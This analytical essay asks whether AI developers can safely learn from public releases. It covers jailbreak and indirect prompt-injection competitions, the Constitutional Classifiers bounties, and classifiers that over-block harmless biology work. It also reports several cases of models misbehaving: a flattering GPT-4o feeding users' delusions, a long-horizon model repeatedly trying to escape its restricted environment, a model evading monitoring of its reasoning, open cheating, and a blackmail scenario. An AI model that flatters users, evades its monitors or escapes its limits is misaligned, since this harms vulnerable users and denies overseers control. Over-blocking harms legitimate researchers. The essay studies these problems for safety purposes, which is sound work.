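The first two rows count people who seem to be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse, and any group this large will include some. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors because the signs are so rare. At a rate of 0.01%, a million messages contain 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten of the messages it flags will actually show these signs. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. Mental health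 professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since 5–15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

OpenAI's February and May 2026 updates on this work give no new rates. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像*, 2026). So even if the percentages have stayed the same, each may now represent about a quarter more people.

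OpenAI has made progress on the answers themselves. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls in September 2025, along with a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. After an update to GPT-5 in October, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% on a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, and from 50% to 97% on a similar test of emotional reliance. OpenAI had chosen these conversations to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers, a smaller but still large improvement. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for every new model.

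Long conversations remained a weak point. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford whose team tested GPT-5 that October, praised its advice but found that it could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy in which a separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can consult these notes for a limited time, even in a new conversation. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI reported only these relative gains, not the underlying rates.

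OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles difficult requests from real use more safely than its predecessor, including requests that are dangerous only in context, and applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. But in October the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that protections OpenAI had promised in "ChatGPT for Teens" were not working as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported that warnings to parents had failed. Parents may rely on these alerts because they cannot see the conversations, so it is also hard for them to notice when an alert fails to arrive.

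Commercial pressure can also weaken a fix. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. One of his goals was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year, so the safer model was now at a disadvantage on the kind of measure that had favoured HH in April.

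### Which failures reach the developer

The number of reports a developer receives depends on three things:

reports per day = conversations per day × failure rate × chance that an affected user reports it

Suppose ChatGPT has 120 million conversations a day and one affected user in a thousand complains. A fault in one of every thousand conversations would produce 120 reports a day, and OpenAI would soon know about it. A fault in one of every 10 million would occur 12 times a day but produce only about one report every 12 weeks, and whoever read that report might well take it for a fluke.

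The chance that someone will report a failure varies enormously. It is high for obviously strange behaviour, such as a chatbot declaring love or suddenly mentioning goblins often. Adversarial prompts also come to light easily because many people who find them like to show them off. Public use is a very good way to find failures like these, often quickly.

Public use is a poor way to find failures that the model's answer conceals, such as calculator hacking. Automated audits can catch these failures if they are common enough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation can detect only failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages.

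When harm is delayed, the developer's logs may contain no evidence of it. A conversation can end normally, and the developer may first hear of the consequences from a reporter or a lawyer. Failures that please users are worse, because users rate them highly. If the developer trains on those ratings, more public use makes the model more likely to repeat the failures.

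## Do adversarial prompts found by the public lead to lasting fixes?

Public use gives developers many adversarial prompts to learn from. But if a developer only blocks each published prompt, attackers can keep writing new ones. A lasting fix also has to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### Two kinds of fix

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model to refuse, or by adding a safeguard classifier without changing the model. OpenAI has recently put more work into retraining. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests new models against the jailbreaks it found in earlier ones, so that an old weakness doesn't return unnoticed.

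There is some evidence that Astra learned more than a list of known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that other AI models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and Astra still had high refusal rates. It also improved on tests where a different kind of attacker could read its answers and adapt.

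An attacker who keeps trying could still get past a model with a 91.5% refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59), which shows why developers want a second layer of protection. This figure is not an estimate of real risk, because the test prompts are much harder than ordinary requests and OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public product.

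Developers can change a classifier more quickly than the model it protects. After Amazon researchers reported the bypass that led to the temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

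Both kinds of fix can make a model refuse legitimate requests. Retraining does not always have this effect. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This creates what it calls a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary will usually unlock only something harmless.

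Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than ever before. At launch, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists were affected much more because the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

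### One-off and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks get an answer to only one question, but a universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of forbidden requests in a subject, in effect giving the attacker a model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, accurate help with many steps, and could not easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

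They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose an attacker needs detailed answers for all ten steps of a process and has a 60% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because the same method works at nearly every step.

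Anthropic has proposed rating the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on its breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could get hold of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero. For example, a method that made a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but security scanners can now detect that flaw.

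### Paying people to break the classifiers

Anthropic tested its classifiers by inviting people to attack them. To build the classifiers, its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to generate examples from the list, then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them as jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen the model's answer as it was written, so that the system could stop an answer partway through.

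In the first trial, the company invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be thousands of hours higher or lower. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

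Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading. Some asked milder versions of the questions, and others produced very long answers that happened to score points. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Finding the bug was useful, although it was unrelated to the classifier's judgement.

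The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could have been chance. This version cut the success rate of a set of artificially generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

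The classifiers stopped many more attacks than Claude's safety training did. When the researchers replayed a sample of the prompts from the first trial, 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against the trained one. With both classifiers added, 0.5% succeeded. The rates without classifiers are low because many participants had already watered down their questions to get past the classifiers.

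In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions, all about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

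The two trials are hard to compare. In the demonstration, participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed vulnerabilities as they appeared. Still, participants in the demonstration found a universal jailbreak, which no one had done in the longer invited trial.

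### The 2026 version

Anthropic later found a weakness in the old design. One classifier checked the prompt and the other checked the answer, so an attacker could make each look harmless separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This is closer to a lasting fix than blocking particular attacks, because it removes the weakness that a whole class of them relied on.

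The researchers measured the improvement by counting serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new classifier. The old rate would have produced about four in that many attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. A version that used less compute, by sending only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier, gave stronger evidence, although the questions and prizes had changed by then. Attackers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, when the old rate would have produced about 11.

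The final version starts with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run. This version flagged only 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic and used less than a fortieth as much compute as the first classifier of the new design. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attacks.

That result is encouraging, but the public demonstration had lasted more than twice as many hours. Participants in the bounty for the cheaper intermediate version had also found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme then found some with automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do.

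Even a successful jailbreak can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while making it answer in the disguised forms required by two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The large difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

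### A crowd attacks AI agents

Attackers can also hide instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an agent reads, a method called indirect prompt injection. The agent may follow these instructions without its user knowing.

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces and services, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The agents used 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and participants repeatedly got each model to break its rules. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%.

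The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks often transferred from one model to another, especially from a well-defended model to a weaker one or between models from the same company. They also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

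Because attacks transfer, a flaw that one company has fixed may still endanger another company's users. Transfer can also help defenders, since a developer can test its model on attacks found elsewhere. OpenAI did this with 1,810 attacks from later Gray Swan competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had, on average, an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts. The outside test is much less reassuring, although the two figures use different attacks and count success differently.

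In the 2025 competition, more capable models were not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks, and giving models more time to reason made little difference. These results give little support to the rumours Alexander had heard that greater intelligence might help, so resistance seems to depend mainly on how much work a developer puts into it.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but for some kinds of request its experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives times of 10 minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one, which are probably the basis for that figure.

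This progress was uneven across subjects. Getting a model to help with biological misuse took about five hours, but getting other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Developers had apparently defended the subjects they considered most dangerous and done much less elsewhere. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and their developers cannot force people to install a fix.

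The institute's experts have continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. In February they announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the spring they found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

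Claude Fable 5 has held up better. Anthropic says that before the model's launch in June, the institute, the US government and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. They and others did find lesser ones. 0DIN, a bug-bounty firm, tried the jailbreaks in its catalogue on successive Claude models: 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is probably too low, because Fable 5's withdrawal cut the test short. The trend still suggests that fixes for old jailbreaks mostly carry over to new models. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

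### Was Alexander right about determined experts?

Alexander had predicted that only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives would still be able to break OpenAI's chatbot. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested something close to this by estimating how much an attacker with little expertise would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to combine known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts.

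It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone.

By mid-2026, Alexander's forecast had roughly come true for the most dangerous subjects at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not elsewhere. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class with an existing defence, and that some of the successful attacks used material anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes. The public had found these flaws, but some developers had not applied the fixes that others were already using.

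His comparison with computer security also has a limit. An expert who finds a jailbreak can publish it or build it into a tool, and people with no expertise can then use it until the developer responds. FAR.AI's prices cover only the search for an attack, and copying one that is already known may cost nothing.

### Launch, bounty or expert team

Developers can get adversarial prompts from a public launch, a bounty or competition, or an expert team. These sources differ in which prompts they produce and who learns of them first.

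| | Public launch | Bounty or competition | Expert team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Anyone, on any subject | Hundreds or thousands of people, on targets the organiser chooses | A few specialists, who study one system in depth |
| Cost | No prizes, but the public bears any harm | $55,000 to $172,000 in prizes for each of the three events described above, plus staff and computing | Skilled staff and special access |
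| Who learns of a flaw first | Whoever finds it, often followed by the public | Usually the organiser, if participants follow the rules | The team, then the developer |

Prizes buy a surprising amount of work. Anthropic's invited trial paid $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour, and the agent competition paid less than $3 per successful attack. Participants also worked for recognition and the chance of a larger prize, so a company might not be able to hire them at those rates.

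A company can give expert testers access that it would not give the public. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off individual defences so that the experts could test the others separately. Such access helps a developer learn why an attack works, which it needs to know to fix more than that one attack.

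A launch lets far more people test a model, but their reports can be hard to judge. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A competition sets rules in advance for judging such claims. Anthropic now also runs a standing programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

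Developers can have a crowd attack a model before releasing it to everyone. The 2025 agent competition included several models that were not yet public, and Gray Swan has held more public competitions since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on commercial agents, which Reflection is sponsoring with other frontier developers. Developers therefore have much less reason to rely on a public launch to find jailbreaks in subjects they already know are dangerous.

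A bounty is much less useful for faults that nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic could offer a prize for getting its model to answer questions about chemical weapons because it already knew it wanted to block those answers. OpenAI would have had to suspect that GPT-4o was too flattering before it could offer a prize for evidence of the problem.

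## When does learning from public failures stop being acceptable?

Using a public launch as a test means letting some failures happen to real people to prevent later ones. Alexander thought this could work for ChatGPT and its next few successors. He joked that it might even work for armed drones, if their makers set aside money for the victims' families. He expected it to stop working once a single failure would be disastrous or a model behaved well only while people were watching.

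The argument against using release as a test has two further premises, that some releases and harms are irreversible and that some of the people harmed never agreed to take part. Even if all four premises are true, developers can still learn a great deal from public use. The premises limit when it is acceptable to learn this way, and most of the dispute is about whether frontier models have reached those limits.

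### When one failure is too many

Safety standards measure risk by combining the severity of a harm with its likelihood, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. If a developer will repair a fault once it notices it, a short calculation gives the number of failures to expect:

expected failures = failure rate × uses per day × days until repair

Suppose a fault occurs in one of every million uses, people use the model 100 million times a day, and the developer needs three days to notice and repair the fault. The expected number of failures is 1/1,000,000 × 100,000,000 × 3 = 300.

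A delay of three days is realistic for an obvious fault, since OpenAI took about four days to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is far too optimistic for a fault that users like. Altman received emails from people with delusions about ChatGPT in March 2025, and OpenAI's main update for such conversations came in October. At the same daily rate, a delay of 200 days would mean 20,000 failures instead of 300.

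If the failures are rude answers, the developer should release the model and repair it. Three hundred people would get an unpleasant reply, but the model would be better for everyone who used it later. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once before launch, the developer would need about three million random test conversations. Holding back a useful product for that long would probably be worse for people than the rude answers.

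If each failure causes a death, the same arithmetic gives 300 deaths, and nothing the developer might learn could justify them. The developer should not release the model until it has good evidence that the failure rate is far lower.

Faster repair reduces the number of rude answers, but it does not help when one failure is too many. At 100 failures a day, the first comes on average about 14 minutes after launch. A developer that repaired the fault within an hour would still expect about four failures. Even an instant repair would come too late, because the developer learns of the fault from the first failure. Whether that failure happens depends only on the failure rate at launch and the amount of use.

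At 100 million uses a day, that rate would have to be below one in 3.65 trillion to keep the chance of even one failure in a year under 1%. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 11 trillion test conversations without a failure to establish this, so it cannot rely on sampling conversations.

OpenAI plans to rely on several defences at once. If a classifier caught 99.9% of the failures in the example, the expected number over three days would fall from 300 to 0.3, which still leaves a 26% chance of at least one failure. The calculation assumes that the classifier misses cases at random. But an attacker can write a prompt that gets past both the model and the classifier, and other people can reuse it, so real failures may come in clusters.

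In 2022 OpenAI had the simpler defence that ChatGPT was not capable of much harm. Developers lose that defence as their models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that AI was already better than people at hacking into computer systems and escaping from them, according to Fortune (2026). He expected the risks to keep growing.

### Models that behave well only while watched

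A developer can learn only from failures it can see. Alexander compared a model that hides its failures to a criminal who behaves in front of the police station but commits crimes in a dark alley.

Models can already recognise many tests, but public use will still expose a model that behaves well in tests and badly in ordinary use, and may do so better than anything the developer tried beforehand. Public use is a less reliable test if the model can also detect which ordinary uses its developer monitors, or if it misbehaves only when it has a good chance of succeeding. A long record of good public behaviour is then weak evidence of how the model will act when it is unmonitored or likely to succeed, and the first visible failure may be a large one.

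Retraining a model after each incident can make further misbehaviour harder to detect, because it penalises only the misbehaviour the developer has caught. The model may stop misbehaving or learn to avoid detection, and the developer's logs could look the same in both cases.

Much of the rule-breaking that developers have reported in 2026 was fairly open. METR took some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol not hiding its cheating. However, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions. This is evidence that the model can hide what it is doing, though not that it regularly does. Still, a developer can no longer assume, as Alexander did with ChatGPT, that its model is too simple to hide anything.

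### Harm that nobody can undo

OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep their copies, remove the safeguards and ignore every later fix, so a failure in those copies can last indefinitely.

OpenAI accepts that before sharing a model's weights widely, a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify the model, including by fine-tuning it. The developer therefore has to test both the version it publishes and the most dangerous version that someone could feasibly make from it.

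A release may cause harm that the developer can't undo by withdrawing the model. Withdrawal doesn't bring back a person who has died, delete sexualised pictures from other people's computers or make an attacker forget instructions that work.

The most extreme failure is what OpenAI calls "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". OpenAI treats its uncertainty about such outcomes as a reason to learn by releasing models. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that this is the wrong conclusion. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, MIRI argues, developers should wait until they know how to build it without causing it.

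Each position suits a different kind of harm. When a mistake is recoverable, trying something is often the easiest way to reduce uncertainty. When it is not, waiting leaves the developer able to release the model later. But waiting also has drawbacks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) warns that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, although he also says that building it too fast is reckless.

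### People who never agreed

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from AI, accused OpenAI of "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do this (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

Makers of cars and medicines also discover faults after they start selling their products, but they do not decide alone how much risk the public should bear. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers apply their risk thresholds unevenly and often leave out a safety margin for errors in their own tests.

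People who sign up for a chatbot accept its terms and usually know that it makes mistakes. They have given some consent to ordinary errors, but hardly to weeks of flattery that end in a delusion. Chatbots can also harm people who have not agreed to anything. Grok, for example, could sexualise photographs of women and children who had never used it.

A developer can recruit volunteers for an early trial, but it cannot get consent from everyone a public model might affect. The practical alternative is for a public authority to set limits on their behalf. The objection that these people have not consented is therefore mainly an objection to companies deciding alone which risks are acceptable, and it would be much weaker if an accountable regulator decided instead.

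Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thought the company was treating concerns as alarmist and demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would act on them. That standard is reasonable for rude answers, which the company can correct later. For severe harm, however, established risk management puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may release a product only once it has judged the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce the risk and assess it again, or not release the product.

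### Small steps and large jumps

OpenAI's case for learning from release depends on continuous progress, so that one model's failures prepare the company for the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He said some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones, and he found the company's argument for continuity unconvincing.

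Evidence supports both views. In nine of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In those categories, OpenAI's knowledge of the old model was still a good guide to the new one.

Other faults appear suddenly. Emergent misalignment, for example, was almost absent in weaker models but frequent in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped at the limits of their restricted environment, while a model trained to work for long periods often kept looking for a way out. Persistence may have increased gradually from model to model, but the consequences changed abruptly once a model was persistent enough to succeed.

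A smooth series of releases is also not enough if new models arrive faster than evidence about the old ones, because developers will then be relying on outdated lessons. The harm from long conversations with ChatGPT, for example, took months to become clear. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of 2026, and that developers must slow down to give risk prevention time to keep up.

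### Fixing the symptom or the cause

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks iterative deployment can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but is very dangerous if they only patch one symptom after another. He was writing about the persistent model, which OpenAI had used only internally, paused, and then restored with new safeguards. In his view, OpenAI had become better at catching the model's attempts to get around its restrictions but had not removed its motivation to try.

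OpenAI's account, published before his criticism, contains some evidence of a deeper repair. The company built new tests from the incidents and found that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. It had also noticed that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

However, OpenAI published no figures for these improvements. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions when it replayed a small set of earlier cases, but did not say whether the model attempted fewer. Its evidence is therefore stronger for better detection than for a change in what the model tries to do.

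A developer can tell a patch from a deeper repair by testing the model in situations unlike the incidents that prompted the fix, as Kutasov and colleagues did with Claude. If developers routinely reported such tests after public failures, outsiders could judge whether Mowshowitz's criticism applied.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2022 that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they operate an AI system that would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from a mistake that kills everyone. Yudkowsky also expected that many problems would appear only once systems were capable enough to be dangerous, and that others would return after developers had suppressed them with an early patch.

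Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agrees that there will be a critical attempt. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can create small-scale versions of the problem, including models that deceive their trainers, and study them in advance. Developers can also continue training as a model's abilities gradually increase, so it never moves from safe to dangerous conditions in one drastic leap.

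Christiano also doubts that a model could hide its abilities until the critical moment. Developers constantly train models to do impressive work, and that training selects against models that hold back. He expects slightly less capable systems to come before any that could overpower humanity.

Later research supports him on one point. Anthropic learned relevant lessons from its hidden-goal experiment and its blackmail scenario, using models that posed no threat to humanity. But nobody has yet tested whether such lessons hold for a model that could succeed in taking control, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

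Christiano's argument also supports public launch less than it first appears to, because most of his examples are laboratory experiments, which a developer can run before releasing anything. He agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, even though the science may be manageable.

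### Whether a small failure changes anything

Alexander was less pessimistic than some people because he hoped the first few failures would be small. They have been small by his standard, the survival of the planet, but not for the families of people who died after conversations with ChatGPT. The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to the warning he had in mind, since it was serious and visible but recoverable.

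He also thought much would depend on whether companies then changed their strategy. They may not if a failure is easy to patch. After OpenAI removed ChatGPT's most obvious flattery, the outcry faded, though milder flattery remained. Scandal isn't always enough either. xAI was slow to respond to the outcry over Grok's sexualised images.

A developer is more likely to change course after a failure if it has decided in advance how to respond. It could publish a list of incidents that would stop a release, name the person who makes the decision, and specify what evidence would allow work to resume. Some companies already have thresholds that require them to withhold a model or stop developing it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these thresholds are usually based on capability. A model could stay below them while repeatedly ignoring its instructions.

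Leading developers announced changes at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the delay proactive, not a response to a specific security incident.

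On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. This would add significantly to learning from release, because the safeguards would have to come before the failures.

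These plans may still be inadequate. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, considers Anthropic's new position a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably international coordination.

### The facts in dispute

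OpenAI agrees with its critics that learning from release has a limit. In 2025 it wrote that a model's risks might become unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, OpenAI might test the model only in secure settings, or release technologies the model had developed but not the model itself. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic, and suggests that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. *Our principles* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy.

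The remaining disagreement is largely about facts. One question is whether smaller failures with the same cause will come before catastrophic ones. Christiano expects useful warnings of this kind, while Yudkowsky expects some of the worst problems to appear only when it is too late. Another question is whether models behave the same way when they could do serious harm unobserved. It also matters whether fixes made after one incident prevent different ones, and whether developers can make those fixes before the next model arrives.

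How much these facts matter depends on the worst failure a particular model could plausibly cause. If the developer can reverse the harm or compensate for it, public use can be a reasonable test even while the other facts are uncertain. If the worst failure is mass death, the developer needs convincing evidence on all of these facts before launch. The same model may tell rude jokes and be able to help someone build a weapon. A public launch exposes people to both risks, so the developer has to base its decision on the more serious one.

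## Does staged release make a model safer?

In a staged release, a developer gives successively wider groups access to one model and decides before each expansion whether to continue. In iterative deployment, by contrast, the developer uses the release of one model to improve the next.

Because staged release does not change the model, it helps only if the developer learns something from the early users and acts on it, or if those users do something useful with their head start.

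### Who goes first, what to watch and when to stop

Who should get a model first depends on the purpose of the staged release. To find faults, a developer needs early users who resemble the public, such as a random 1% of its customers. To let people prepare for attacks, it needs early users who can repair the systems that attackers would target, such as the makers of web browsers. One group rarely serves both purposes, because a random sample of customers includes few people who maintain important software, and security engineers are unlikely to notice that a chatbot flatters lonely people.

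The developer also has to track measures that would reveal the harm. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a few users first, but it tracked ratings and usage, which flattery improves. Each stage must last long enough for the harm to appear. Solaiman (2023) estimates in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

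A staged release can amount to an ordinary launch done more slowly if the developer has not decided what would stop it from widening access further. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. Ziosi and colleagues note that some rules, including European ones, require a company to give its reasons for going ahead. But a company can write those reasons afterwards, so they constrain it less than a stopping rule set in advance.

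### GPT-2 in four steps

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared misuse such as mass-produced disinformation, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

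Anyone could download each version OpenAI published, so the stages mainly expanded what was available rather than who could use it. Only a few outsiders had early access to the full model. In August, OpenAI named four research partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after someone had fine-tuned it.

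In an early study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement. It added that a partner's finding, or malicious use of that version, could change its plan to release the largest one.

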